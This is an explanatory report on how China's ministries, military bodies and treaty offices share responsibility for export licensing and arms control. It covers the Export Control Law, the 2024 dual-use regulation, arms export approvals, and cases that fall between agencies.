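# How China Divides Authority over Arms Control and Export Licensing

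## Background: the state bodies, the rules and the kinds of controlled export

Arms control covers the treaties and undertakings by which states limit weapons. Export control extends that effort to companies by regulating which goods, materials and technologies may leave the country and who may receive them. A state that has promised not to spread nuclear, chemical or biological weapons must stop its own firms from selling the means to make them, usually by requiring a licence. Governments also use licences to protect their own security and economic interests. Chinese law includes both non-proliferation and these national interests among its reasons for export control.

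China divides export control among several agencies, according to the English text of the government's 2021 white paper on the subject, published by China Daily. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) licenses most goods that have both civilian and military uses, often together with other departments. The State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (SASTIND), the civilian regulator of the defence industry, and the Equipment Development Department of the Central Military Commission (CMC) are responsible for arms exports. The China Atomic Energy Authority (CAEA) shares responsibility for nuclear exports with MOFCOM, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) reviews exports of controlled chemicals. The General Administration of Customs (Customs) enforces the rules at the border. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs takes part in reviewing licence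 applications and conducts treaty diplomacy.

### The State Council, the military and the Party

The State Council, headed by the premier, is China's central government. It oversees the ministries and some agencies that are not ministries, such as Customs. SASTIND is one level lower, as an administration under MIIT.

The CMC commands the armed forces and does not answer to the State Council, so neither the premier nor the commerce minister can give orders to the CMC's Equipment Development Department. This separation explains why the export control rules repeatedly call for approval from both bodies. Under the National People's Congress' *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), the departments must submit major policies, temporary controls and outright export bans to the State Council for approval, and in some cases to the CMC as well. Exports of major weapons always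 need the approval of both.

The Chinese Communist Party leads both hierarchies. Its general secretary, Xi Jinping, also chairs the CMC, and he signed the Export Control Law as state president. The legal texts state the Party's role in export control only as a general principle. Article 3 of the State Council's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024), which governs goods with both civilian and military uses, requires the work to adhere to Party leadership. The matching article of the 2020 law mentions a "holistic view of national security" but not the Party. Neither text gives a Party body any task in granting licences, so the added wording indicates the Party's final political authority but not who handles applications.

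### Four ranks of rule

Chinese export control rules have four main ranks, and a lower-ranked rule may not contradict a higher one. The highest are laws, which the National People's Congress (the legislature) or its Standing Committee adopts. The Standing Committee adopted one of these, the Export Control Law, on 17 October 2020, and it took effect on 1 December.

Administrative regulations come next, which the State Council issues and the premier signs. One example is the dual-use regulation, State Council Order No. 792, which Premier Li Qiang signed on 30 September 2024 and which took effect on 1 December. It turns the law's general terms into procedures, with documents to file and deadlines to meet.

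One or more ministries can then issue a departmental rule. One still in force is MOFCOM's *两用物项和技术进出口许可证管理办法* (2005), the measures on import and export licences for dual-use items and technologies, which made MOFCOM responsible for those licences nationwide. The measures refer to regulations that no longer exist. MOFCOM published a draft replacement on 16 September 2025 and took comments for a month. Most of the changes are technical and bring the text into line with the 2024 regulation, according to CISTEC's *両用品目輸出許可証管理弁法（修訂草案）の意見公開募集に関する通知について* (2025), a notice from a Japanese centre that advises companies on export control.

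The lowest rank is the ministry announcement, a short public notice that usually covers one group of goods or one set of destinations. In October 2026, MOFCOM, Customs and the Equipment Development Department jointly announced that certain drone autopilots, engines and technologies would need an export licence from 18 November (Xinhua, *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items*, 2026). Two State Council bodies and a military department signed the notice, which is how a rule can bind people in both the government and the armed forces. The CMC can also issue its own military regulations, which fall outside the four ranks.

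An announcement's legal force comes from higher-ranking rules. The notice that introduced the 2026 licensing catalogue, MOFCOM's *2026 年度《两用物项和技术进出口许可证管理目录》* (2025), opens by citing the Export Control Law, the 2024 regulation, the 2005 measures and the control list of dual-use items, in that order. It also shows that the 2005 measures were still in use at the end of 2025, after the comment period on their replacement had closed. Some announcements also need approval from a higher body. The State Council approved the controls on dredging equipment that MOFCOM and Customs announced in October 2026, according to Global Times' *China announces optimized export controls on certain dredger-related items, effective November 18* (2026).

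The two lower ranks are not clearly separated. *中国の両用品目輸出管理規制* (竹田 2026), a Japanese lawyer's overview of China's dual-use controls, counts both the dual-use control list and the annual licensing catalogue as departmental rules, although the ministries publish the catalogue by announcement. The label matters less to exporters than how quickly ministries can change what needs a licence, which they can do within weeks, without waiting for a new law or State Council regulation.

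### How the Export Control Law is built

The law has 49 articles in five chapters. The first chapter sets out purposes, definitions and the duties of departments. The second covers control lists, licences and checks on foreign buyers, and has two short sections of special rules, one for dual-use items and one for military products. The third gives the authorities powers to inspect and investigate, and the fourth sets penalties. The fifth deals with matters such as transit and re-export, and its Article 48 allows China to take countermeasures against a country that abuses export controls in a way that harms China.

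The law names Customs, which checks licences at the border, but none of the departments that decide on licences. Article 5 refers only to "state export control authorities", meaning whichever departments of the State Council and the CMC have export control functions, but the 2024 regulation puts the State Council's department for commerce, which is MOFCOM, in charge of dual-use items.

In Article 2, **export control** covers any ban or restriction on moving controlled items out of the country, or on a Chinese citizen or organisation providing them to a foreign person or organisation. The second kind of transfer doesn't have to cross a border. Controlled items include technical documents and data, so on a plain reading, an engineer in Shanghai who hands controlled drawings to a foreign visitor has exported them. Under the 2024 regulation, gifts, exhibitions, joint projects and aid count as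 well as sales. Its English translator notes that the territory in question is mainland China, so a shipment from Shenzhen to Hong Kong is also an export.

A **control list** names the items that need a licence. China keeps separate lists for dual-use items, military products, nuclear exports and controlled chemicals. The authorities can also put an unlisted item under temporary control for up to two years. For dual-use items, the 2024 regulation allows two extensions, so a temporary control can last at most six years before MOFCOM must either drop it or add the item to the list. English translations also use "control list" for the list of foreign importers and buyers with whom Chinese exporters may not trade freely. The 2021 white paper more clearly calls this second list the restricted name list.

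A **licence** is the authorities' permission to export, on stated terms and for a limited time. Listed items and items under temporary control generally need one, but for some routine exports of dual-use items, such as goods returned to a foreign user after repair, the 2024 regulation lets exporters register and obtain a certificate instead. Other goods also need a licence if the exporter knows, should know or has been told by the authorities that they may endanger national security or interests, help someone make weapons of mass destruction, or be used for terrorism. This "catch-all" provision makes companies partly responsible for judging whether goods outside the lists need a licence.

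The law uses the terms **end user** and **end use** repeatedly without defining them. In ordinary trade language, the end user is the person or organisation that will ultimately use the item, and the end use is what they will use it for. If a Chinese factory sells a drone engine to a trading company in Dubai, which passes it to a surveying firm in Kenya, the trading company is the importer, the surveying firm is the end user and mapping is the end use. Exporters must file documents that certify both the end user and the end use. The end user must promise not to change the use or pass the item on without the Chinese authorities' consent.

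Who will use an item, and for what purpose, can matter more than the item itself. In January 2026 MOFCOM imposed controls on every dual-use item bound for Japan if the user or the purpose was military, or if the item would otherwise add to Japan's military capability. In *China's Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026*, Yu and Zhang (2026), two lawyers at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun, contrast this with earlier measures, which targeted particular companies or goods.

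### The four kinds of controlled export

Article 2 of the law covers dual-use items, military products, nuclear items and a fourth, open-ended category. Dual-use items are goods, technologies and services that have civilian uses but also have military uses or add to military potential, especially those that could help to make or deliver weapons of mass destruction. Machine tools, pumps and software can qualify, depending on their performance.

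Military products are equipment, special production equipment and related goods, technologies and services for military purposes. The state keeps a monopoly on exporting them. A company must first be accredited as an arms exporter, then get approval for the particular export, and then apply for a licence.

The nuclear category covers nuclear materials, nuclear equipment, the non-nuclear materials that reactors need, and related technologies and services. A high-precision machine that could make parts for either uranium centrifuges or cars would instead be a nuclear dual-use item and fall under the dual-use rules. The law has no section on nuclear exports, and under Article 46, other laws and regulations apply to whatever it does not settle about them.

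The fourth category covers other goods, technologies and services related to national security and interests or to treaty duties such as nonproliferation. The law gives no examples and sets no technical limit. The State Council set the procedure in 2024, when Article 47 of its regulation applied the dual-use rules to these items as well. A newly controlled item that is neither a weapon nor nuclear therefore comes under MOFCOM's procedures unless another rule places it elsewhere.

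One large group of exports falls outside the dual-use regime. MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology issue the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export under the Foreign Trade Law and a regulation on technology trade, neither of which belongs to that regime, according to the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). The AI technologies that the two ministries proposed to control in October 2026 would go into this catalogue.

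### From six regulations to one law

Before 2020 China had no general export control law. According to the 2021 white paper, published in China Daily, the government had issued six administrative regulations since the 1990s, each for one field: controlled chemicals, nuclear exports, arms, nuclear dual-use items, missile technology and dual-use biological agents. A separate set of measures covered certain other chemicals and the equipment to make them.

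MOFCOM drafted a law that would rank above all six regulations. The State Council took public comments on the draft in June and July 2017, and the Standing Committee considered it in December 2019, June 2020 and October 2020, according to *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* on NPC Observer, a site that follows the Chinese legislature. The law supplied common rules on lists, temporary controls, blocked buyers and supervision, but the six older regulations remained in force, so for four years dual-use exporters had to consult both.

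A new State Council regulation ended that arrangement for dual-use items on 1 December 2024. It annulled three of the six, along with the chemical measures, and a single control list replaced the separate texts' lists.

| Rules from before 2020 | Position since 1 December 2024 |
|---|---|
| Controlled chemicals regulation | In force |
| Nuclear export regulation | In force |
| Arms export regulation | In force |
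| Nuclear dual-use regulation | Annulled; the dual-use regulation applies |
| Missile technology regulation | Annulled; the first part of its list went to the military products list |
| Biological dual-use regulation | Annulled; the dual-use regulation applies |
| Measures on certain chemicals and equipment (not one of the six) | Annulled; the dual-use regulation applies |

The three surviving regulations all appear in the list of current rules at the end of the government's November 2025 white paper on arms control, which the Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published in English. Yu and Zhang note that State Council provisions that took effect on 1 July 2026 require companies investing abroad to comply with the arms regulation.

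The merger was therefore partial: the 2020 Export Control Law covers the whole system, but only the dual-use rules have since been combined. Arms and nuclear materials kept their own regulations and departments. Where a controlled chemical is also a dual-use item, the chemicals regulation still comes first, and MIIT applies the Export Control Law and the 2024 regulation to anything the chemicals regulation does not cover.

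### Old names in older sources

Documents from the 1990s and 2000s refer to agencies that no longer exist, most of which disappeared in three reorganisations.

- In 2003 the government created MOFCOM, which took over the work of the Ministry of Foreign Trade and Economic Cooperation, or MOFTEC. Licences and rules from before that year bear the older name.
- In 2008 SASTIND replaced the Commission of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense, or COSTIND. The same reorganisation created MIIT, under which SASTIND now sits.
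- In 2016 the CMC broke up the military's four general departments, and its Equipment Development Department took the place of the General Armaments Department.

English names also vary for bodies that have not changed. The 2021 white paper uses both "China Atomic Energy Authority" and "National Atomic Energy Authority" for the CAEA. MOFCOM's licensing office, the Bureau of Security and Control, also has a longer title. In a June 2026 announcement on strategic minerals, MOFCOM (2026) lists the bureau as the issuing unit and adds the name Bureau of Industry Security and Import-Export Control in brackets. The 2024 regulation refers to bodies by function, such as the State Council department for commerce, so a change of name would not by itself require an amendment.

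## Which department controls which kind of export

The Export Control Law does not name the departments that decide on licences, so exporters have to look elsewhere to find out where to apply. The 2021 white paper names the departments for each type of controlled export. But it came out three years before the State Council rewrote the dual-use rules, so each entry needs checking against current law.

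A **lead department** is the one that the rules make responsible for a decision, even when it must consult others. Article 4 of the 2024 regulation makes MOFCOM the lead department for dual-use items. MOFCOM receives licence applications, grants or refuses them, and punishes violations, except those that other laws leave to Customs. It also answers exporters who cannot tell whether their product is a dual-use item.

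In a **joint review**, several departments examine the same application, each within its own field. Article 17 of the regulation allows MOFCOM to review an application alone or with "relevant national departments", but MOFCOM makes the decision either way. The regulation does not name those departments, specify when MOFCOM must consult them or give any of them a veto. The white paper fills part of this gap by describing a consultation mechanism for dual-use items. Its members are MOFCOM, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, MIIT, SASTIND, CAEA and the CMC Equipment Development Department. Other bodies, such as the National Health Commission, join for goods in their field.

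Consultation matters partly because MOFCOM both promotes and restricts exports, and these jobs can conflict (Medeiros 2005). In *Chasing the Dragon*, a RAND Corporation study of China's export controls, Medeiros wrote that this could affect the decisions of senior officials who know little about weapons proliferation, and he saw a similar arrangement in the US Department of Commerce. The other members of the mechanism bring different priorities, although MIIT and SASTIND also look after industries that want to export.

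MOFCOM's quota and licence bureau may issue a licence for a trade that another department approved, so a licence from the bureau does not show that MOFCOM decided the case. Under MOFCOM's notice on the 2026 licensing catalogue, for example, the Ministry of Ecology and Environment approves imports of radioactive isotopes, and the importer then collects the licence from the bureau. Medeiros described the role of MOFCOM's licensing bureau in exports as "strictly administrative".

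### Authority follows the item

The kind of item determines the lead department, regardless of the seller or destination. A state-owned arms manufacturer applies to MOFCOM to export a dual-use machine tool, like any other company. A private machinery firm cannot use MOFCOM's procedure to sell artillery abroad, because artillery is a military product and the firm would need accreditation as an arms exporter.

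MOFCOM also issues measures that restrict dual-use exports to particular countries, because authority depends on the type of item. *中国出口管制的常态化演进* (2026), a review of the previous year's policy by Jiang, Xiong and Shi of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, describes MOFCOM's January 2026 ban on dual-use exports for military use in Japan and its 2024 announcement tightening dual-use exports to the United States. In June 2026, the ministry's security bureau also added 20 Japanese entities, including the National Institute for Defense Studies, to the list of restricted buyers in MOFCOM's *Announcement No. 27 of 2026*. The arms export authorities would handle an embargo on Chinese arms sales to Japan.

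United Nations sanctions have worked in a similar way. According to *China's evolving nuclear export control regime* (Xu, 2019), a paper by a researcher at an institute of China's state nuclear company, MOFCOM and other authorities published a 236-page list in 2013 of dual-use items that companies could not export to North Korea. The ban stemmed from Security Council sanctions, and the Ministry of Foreign Affairs deals with the Council, but the ban still went through MOFCOM, which controlled the goods.

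The lead department for a dual-use application stays the same whatever the destination or exporter. The destination can affect which other departments take part. Article 10 of the 2024 regulation requires MOFCOM to work with departments such as those for foreign affairs and customs when it assesses the risk of exporting to a country. Who the exporter is affects what it may export and under which licence. For example, a company with a recent serious violation cannot get a general licence, and only accredited companies may export arms.

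### The tracks and their current legal basis

The table below compares the white paper's divisions with the rules now in force. The last row adds the open-ended category of items that the 2024 regulation placed under MOFCOM's procedures.

| Kind of export | Lead department | Departments that join | Current legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear dual-use items | MOFCOM | CAEA | 2024 dual-use regulation |
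| Biological dual-use items | MOFCOM | Ministry of Agriculture and Rural Affairs, National Health Commission, others as required | 2024 dual-use regulation |
| Dual-use items related to certain chemicals | MOFCOM | None named | 2024 dual-use regulation |
| Missile-related dual-use items | MOFCOM | SASTIND, CMC Equipment Development Department, others as required | 2024 dual-use regulation |
| Commercial cryptography | MOFCOM | State Cryptography Administration | Cryptography Law and 2024 dual-use regulation |
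| Controlled chemicals | MIIT | MOFCOM, for the accreditation of exporters | Controlled chemicals regulation (1995, revised 2011); 2024 regulation fills gaps |
| Nuclear materials, equipment and technology | CAEA, together with MOFCOM | Others, not named | Nuclear export regulation (1997, revised 2006) |
| Military products | SASTIND and CMC Equipment Development Department | Relevant departments, for major exports | Export Control Law; arms export regulation (1997, revised 2002) |
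| Other items controlled for security or treaty reasons | MOFCOM | As required | Article 47 of the 2024 regulation |

The dates of the older regulations come from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' list of non-proliferation rules, last updated in August 2025. The list still includes the 2002 regulation on biological dual-use items, apparently by mistake, since it omits the nuclear dual-use and missile regulations that the State Council annulled on the same day. Article 50 of the 2024 regulation annulled the biological regulation by name, so an exporter of a controlled pathogen should follow the 2024 text.

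The lead departments in the table have a firmer legal basis than the departments that join them. The 2024 regulation places dual-use items under MOFCOM and controlled chemicals under MIIT, but it does not mention CAEA, SASTIND, the health commission or the cryptography administration. Those four are in the third column because of the white paper, which is a non-binding policy statement. The government appears to have meant the arrangement to continue, since its press release on the 2024 regulation, in CISTEC's Japanese translation, lists keeping the existing management system stable as an aim of the provisions on departmental duties.

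Even the white paper leaves some choice over which departments take part. For biological and missile-related items, it adds "among others as required" to the named departments but doesn't specify who decides when to involve others. For certain chemicals, it names only MOFCOM, but the general consultation mechanism covers all dual-use items, so other departments could also be involved.

Commercial cryptography, meaning encryption for information that is not a state secret, falls under a more specific law, the Cryptography Law. Under this law, MOFCOM draws up the export control list with the State Cryptography Administration and Customs. That list has since become part of the general system. The legal bases cited in the 2025 licensing catalogue include the Cryptography Law and Announcement No. 51 of 2024, in which MOFCOM, MIIT, Customs and the State Cryptography Administration published the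 single dual-use list. MIIT's signature fits its responsibility for controlled chemicals and its general interest in industry.

The nuclear track covers everything in the law's nuclear category, including equipment and technology, although the white paper calls it "nuclear materials". Only organisations designated by the State Council may carry out these exports. The importer must use the goods for peaceful purposes, accept International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards, which check that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use, and obtain China's permission before passing the goods to a third country. Xu explains that the 2006 revision also requires the importing state to have IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear activities, not only at the plant that receives the Chinese goods.

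### Why MIIT has the chemicals and CAEA the nuclear exports

The regulations do not explain why MOFCOM does not lead on controlling these two kinds of export. Part of the reason is probably that China controlled them through the industries before it had a general system for dual-use goods, and the later system left those arrangements in place.

*Bridging the gap* (Huang 2012), a study for the British Foreign Office, describes the 1995 controlled chemicals regulation as part of China's preparation for ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty also affects ordinary factories, because many industrial chemicals can be used to make weapons. In 2008 China reported 1,855 declared facilities, about a third of the world's total, of which international inspectors could visit 1,737. A department that tracks those plants already knows who makes the chemicals and in what quantities. Giving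 it the export reviews avoids a second set of records, although MOFCOM still helps accredit the exporters.

Before 1998, according to Xu, CAEA and the state nuclear company, the China National Nuclear Corporation, together oversaw exports of nuclear goods. The company, which had succeeded the Ministry of Nuclear Industry in 1988, approved its own subsidiaries' sales using "ratification documents" instead of export licences. The foreign trade ministry controlled dual-use goods but had little control over exports by former defence ministries, and the Ministry of Foreign Affairs did not always hear about sensitive sales.

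One such sale led to formal rules. In 1995 a Chinese company sold ring magnets, which are parts for uranium centrifuges, to a Pakistani institute involved in that country's nuclear weapons programme, and the sale became public in 1996. Medeiros interviewed Chinese officials about the case and concluded that it showed them how inadequate their internal controls were. The government issued a regulation on nuclear exports in 1997 and another on nuclear dual-use items in 1998, each with a different lead department. Also in 1998, CAEA, which reviewed nuclear sales, became separate from the nuclear company that made them, and the company lost its role in approving exports.

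Medeiros also notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention specifically requires export control rules, whereas the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not. He found that China responded more readily to specific demands. This helps explain why the chemical regulation came first, but not why an industrial regulator kept the work.

CAEA and SASTIND have both been under MIIT since 2008. The ministry is connected to three of the tracks in the table that MOFCOM does not lead alone. MIIT itself reviews exports of controlled chemicals, CAEA reviews nuclear exports, and SASTIND regulates arms exports with the military. CAEA relies on the State Nuclear Security Technology Center, founded in 2011, for technical support in its approvals.

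SASTIND and CAEA both belong to MIIT, but the white paper lists all three as separate participants in the joint review of dual-use items, each with its own duties. Neither the Export Control Law nor the 2024 regulation requires CAEA or SASTIND to obtain the industry minister's consent before deciding a case. The minister's influence in practice is harder to judge. Half of the six bodies in the consultation mechanism belong to the same ministry, which could make agreement easier or reduce the number of independent views on an application.

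### How China approves an arms export

China requires more approvals for arms than for dual-use goods, and the first comes before a company has found a customer. The state exercises its monopoly on arms exports through accredited trading companies. China Daily's English text of the arms export regulation, *Regulations on Administration of Arms Export* (2015), calls this accreditation a "business operations right". Only a company with legal personality can hold the right, and the company must keep to its approved scope of business. The regulation bars individuals from the trade.

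Huang's 2012 list of 11 authorised companies included China North Industries (Norinco), Poly Science and Technology, and traders for the shipbuilding, electronics and space industries. These companies can compete with one another. The regulation forbids them to push out rivals by unfair means, which would have little purpose if each had its own protected market.

An accredited company then needs a series of approvals for each sale. Under Article 24 of the Export Control Law the authorities review the proposal to export the products, the specific export project and the contract. Huang's account shows how this worked in 2012:

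1. The company submitted an export proposal to SASTIND.
2. SASTIND reviewed it in consultation with the CMC and the Ministry of Foreign Affairs. If the export could affect China's own military capability, it also consulted the General Armaments Department, the predecessor of the Equipment Development Department.
3. After approval, the company completed its negotiations and submitted the contract, with documents from the recipient country such as an end-use certificate. The contract had no effect until SASTIND approved it.
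4. The company used the contract approval to apply to SASTIND for an export licence.
5. Customs checked the licence and cleared the shipment.

The early approval reduces the risk that a Chinese company will promise weapons the government does not want to sell. The contract review lets the authorities check the actual terms, which may have changed during negotiations. By the time the company applies for a licence, the authorities have already made the main policy decision, and Article 17 of the arms regulation gives the authority only ten days to issue the licence.

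Article 26 of the law requires an exporter that has a licence to use an approved military transport company. Arms exporters, research institutes and manufacturers also need approval to take part in international arms exhibitions, even if they do not plan to sign contracts there. Military assistance, military exchanges and exports for China's own operations abroad fall under other rules, not the commercial procedure.

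#### SASTIND and the Equipment Development Department

The regulation refers only to the "competent arms export department of the State". The original 1997 text named the body that accredited companies, which Lehman Law, a Chinese firm, translates as the State Commission for Administration of Arms Trade. The State Council and the CMC amended the regulation in 2002. The current wording lets the government reorganise the work without another amendment, but outsiders cannot tell from it which office has authority.

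According to the white paper, SASTIND and the Equipment Development Department regulate military exports "in accordance with the division of their duties". Their shared work includes accreditation, the three reviews, licensing, supervision and penalties. Neither the white paper nor the Export Control Law specifies which body does which task. In Huang's older account, SASTIND runs the procedure and the military's equipment department advises on some cases. The white paper gives the two bodies equal standing, which may reflect a larger role for the military after the 2016 reorganisation or just a less detailed description.

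The military has practical reasons to take part in export decisions, since a sale can reveal the performance of equipment that Chinese forces use or take up factory capacity that they need. SASTIND can judge what a manufacturer is able to deliver, but the armed forces are better placed to judge what can safely be sold. SASTIND also cannot simply overrule the Equipment Development Department, because the department answers to the CMC.

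#### Major sales

For major military products, the arms export authorities review the case with other relevant departments and then submit it to the State Council and the CMC. Article 24 applies this requirement to the proposal, the project and the contract, so these two bodies may have to consider the same sale more than once. The law does not define "major". Fighter aircraft would presumably qualify and helmets would not, but the authorities have discretion over many products in between.

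The standards for approving a sale are also broad. *China's Policy and Regulations on Arms Trade* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2010) commits the government to exports that help the recipient's legitimate self-defence, do not undermine regional or world peace, and are not used to interfere in the recipient's internal affairs. These principles are broad enough that officials can reach opposite conclusions about the same sale. Huang reports that disagreements over controversial sales had become more common by 2012, and that unresolved cases went to the State Council and the CMC. The government cancelled an arms shipment to Zimbabwe in 2008 after such a dispute, which Huang cites as evidence that the military does not always prevail.

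### Cases near a boundary

The division between tracks works well for a naval gun or a drum of industrial solvent, but it is harder to apply to goods that fit more than one description, and the consequences for the exporter can be large.

#### A missile part that could be a military product

Until December 2024, China's 2002 missile regulation applied different export rules depending on the item and its use. Items in Part I of its list followed the arms export rules. Items in Part II, which covered missile-related goods and technologies, normally went through the dual-use procedure, but followed the arms export rules if the export was for military purposes.

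The 2024 regulation kept only the first half of this arrangement. Article 47 transfers Part I items to the military products list but has no matching provision for Part II items with a military use. If the guidance unit is on the dual-use list, the natural reading is that MOFCOM now leads even when the buyer is a foreign air force, with SASTIND and the Equipment Development Department joining the review.

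The Export Control Law complicates that reading, because it defines military products partly by their military use. The 2002 amendment to the arms regulation narrows the definition by tying arms exports to a published list, but the list is broad. Huang's summary gives it 14 categories, including one for guidance and control devices and a final one for "other products". SASTIND could therefore argue that a unit adapted for a missile belongs on its list, even if the civilian version remains a dual-use item.

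The choice of track can determine whether a sale is possible, because any exporter can ask MOFCOM for a dual-use licence but only an accredited arms trader can apply on the military track. Under Article 14 of the 2024 regulation, the company must first classify the product by its performance, main uses and other characteristics. If it cannot, it may ask MOFCOM, which can consult experts. MOFCOM's answer establishes the ministry's own position, but the regulation does not make it binding on the arms authorities. A serious disagreement would go to the national coordination mechanism. An exporter in doubt would be wise to ask SASTIND as well.

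#### A chemical close to two lists

MIIT oversees exports of chemicals covered by the controlled chemicals regulation, while MOFCOM oversees those on the dual-use list. This division does not exactly follow the Chemical Weapons Convention, because in June 1998 China added ten chemicals to the controlled list from the Australia Group, an informal group of countries that coordinate export controls on chemical and biological goods. Further chemicals from 2002 went to MOFCOM instead, along with production equipment and technology. In the system that Medeiros and Huang describe, a chemical's lead department could therefore depend on when China began to control it.

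Medeiros and Huang disagree about who reviews export applications for chemicals on the treaty's Schedule 3, which have large civilian uses. Medeiros named MOFCOM in a 2005 footnote, whereas Huang in 2012 named the office that implements the treaty. Current rules support Huang's version. The white paper assigns export review for controlled chemicals to MIIT and exempts no group, and Article 47 of the 2024 regulation gives the controlled chemicals rules precedence over the dual-use procedure. MIIT also fills any gaps in those rules, so a gap does not return the case to MOFCOM.

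This settles what happens when one substance appears on both lists. Mixtures are less straightforward because the 2024 regulation sets no minimum concentration at which a product containing a controlled chemical counts as one itself. The answer has to come from the chemicals rules and MIIT's interpretation of them. If a firm sells one customer both a controlled chemical and the listed equipment for processing it, MIIT reviews the chemical and MOFCOM reviews the equipment.

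The two kinds of application can look alike on paper. In Huang's account, MOFCOM's licensing bureau issued the licence after the treaty office had approved the export of a controlled chemical, so both kinds of application ended with a document from the same ministry. Under the same procedure, the treaty office was supposed to send applications for the two most tightly controlled groups of chemicals to the State Council for final approval, but it seldom did.

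#### A chip with controlled encryption

A chip with controlled encryption involves several technical fields but usually has a clear lead department. MOFCOM leads whether the chip is on the dual-use list for its encryption or its computing performance. The State Cryptography Administration joins because of the encryption, and MIIT may take part as a member of the general consultation mechanism. Neither the Cryptography Law's list-making procedure nor the 2024 regulation specifies how much weight MOFCOM must give to the cryptography administration's view of a particular sale.

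If the chip were made for a military radio, SASTIND would take over as the lead agency, because the arms export list includes "electronic products for military purposes". The export would then need to follow SASTIND's procedure and go through an accredited seller. The same circuit in a commercial router would stay under MOFCOM's control. A company that sells one design to both markets has to decide whether changes for the military customer have created a different product, and the published rules have no test for this.

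An exporter cannot treat a missing customs code as proof that the chip is free of controls, because the 2025 licensing catalogue requires a licence for a controlled item whether or not the catalogue gives it a code. Where the catalogue's descriptions differ from the underlying regulations or announcements, the underlying texts prevail.

Finished products are also hard to classify, because the encryption chip may be a small part of a phone, a car or a server. Article 49 of the 2024 regulation allows MOFCOM to apply its rules to goods made abroad that contain specified Chinese dual-use items, but it sets no minimum share for those items. For goods made in China, the regulation has no general rule on when a controlled component makes the product a controlled item. The exporter has to classify the product by its performance and main use, and the catch-all provision can still apply to an unlisted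 product.

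## Who represents China in arms control treaties and who carries them out at home

China controls the export of many chemicals, pathogens and nuclear goods partly because it has promised other states that it will. Usually one department makes those promises abroad and another carries them out.

Each treaty involves up to three jobs. Diplomats negotiate the text and speak for China at later meetings. A **national authority** is the body a state designates to carry out a treaty at home and deal with the treaty's international organisation. It collects information from companies, files declarations and receives foreign inspectors. A licensing department decides whether a particular shipment may leave the country.

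The jobs are easy to confuse because one ministry sometimes does two of them. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and dyes but can also be made into mustard gas. A Chinese factory that produces it reports its output to an office at MIIT, and MIIT also reviews its exports. A laboratory that wants to send a listed pathogen abroad applies to MOFCOM, but the Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MFA) reports to the other members of the biological weapons treaty.

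### The Foreign Ministry's Department of Arms Control

The Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MFA) set up a department for arms control in 1997, when China was joining several demanding treaties in quick succession. Its director-general is Sun Xiaobo. According to the ministry, the department reports on arms control, disarmament, non-proliferation, export control, and global and regional security. It organises policymaking and treaty negotiations in these fields and guides Chinese embassies and missions on them.

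The department's official description gives it a weaker role inside China, where it "works with other departments" to manage cases and "cooperates with other departments" on compliance with treaties. It therefore leads in negotiations but shares the later work with bodies that have authority over factories, laboratories and ports. The description lists export control among the department's subjects but gives it no power to grant or refuse a licence.

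The department did much of the speaking for China at the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) meetings in spring 2025. Sun gave China's statements in the general debate and on nuclear disarmament. The Chinese delegation also made statements on non-proliferation, security assurances for states without nuclear weapons, a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Peaceful uses are largely CAEA's field at home, but in an NPT meeting they are part of a diplomatic position that the MFA has to keep consistent.

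The department also deals with subjects that have no treaty of their own. A 2024 copy of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Department of Arms Control* lists a cyber dialogue with France and an interview with the ministry's coordinator for cyber affairs, alongside talks between Sun and the head of the nuclear test-ban organisation. More recently, the ministry's activities page for the department has carried a spokesperson's remarks on American use of AI in cyberattacks. AI has thus come to the department as an international security issue, through its cyber and military work.

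### The ministry's part in export reviews

When MOFCOM consults the MFA about a dual-use export, the MFA can judge better than the technical departments whether the sale would break a treaty, a Security Council resolution or some other commitment, and how it would affect China's relations with the buyer's country and its neighbours. CAEA, for example, can tell whether a pump would work in an enrichment plant, but it is less able to judge how a government in the region would react to the sale.

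Older studies describe the MFA as the interpreter of China's obligations. In Medeiros' 2005 account, its arms control officials explained to other agencies what China had agreed to and dealt with foreign governments that complained about Chinese sales. The role mattered because many of China's commitments at the time were political statements with few technical details. In May 1996, for example, after the sale of ring magnets to Pakistan became public, the MFA announced that China would not assist nuclear facilities outside international safeguards. Companies had no detailed rules for applying that promise until the State Council issued its nuclear export regulation in 1997, so until then the officials who had worded it were the obvious people to ask what it meant.

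The MFA's interpretive role has probably shrunk since then. China now has published lists and a statutory catch-all provision, so MOFCOM can settle many cases from the text. The MFA's opinion should matter most where the text leaves room for judgment, such as an unlisted item going to a country under partial UN sanctions.

It is hard to establish how much influence the Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MFA) has over export licensing, because China does not publish figures on how often the MFA objects or how often a licence is granted despite its objection. The MFA has no veto over dual-use exports. For arms, it gives its view on a company's initial proposal, before a contract is signed. The seller loses little if the MFA objects at that stage, which probably makes the objection easier to sustain. The 2008 arms shipment to Zimbabwe suggests that foreign policy concerns can also prevail late in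 a sale, though by then the dispute was public and embarrassing.

### Three treaties, three arrangements

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to designate or establish a national authority and tell the treaty organisation which body it is. The other two main treaties on weapons of mass destruction, the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention, have no such requirement. States report on their nuclear activities under separate agreements with the IAEA. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, but its members later agreed to name contact points.

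| | Chemical weapons | Nuclear safeguards | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| International body | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), The Hague | IAEA, Vienna | None, only a small support unit in Geneva |
| Who files China's reports | National office at MIIT | CAEA | MFA, with information from other departments |
| Who receives inspectors | National office at MIIT and its local counterparts | CAEA, with the plant's operator | Nobody, as the treaty has no routine inspections |
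| Who speaks abroad | MFA diplomats | MFA diplomats, and CAEA's chairman at the IAEA's annual conference | MFA diplomats |
| Who leads on exports | MIIT | CAEA, together with MOFCOM | MOFCOM |

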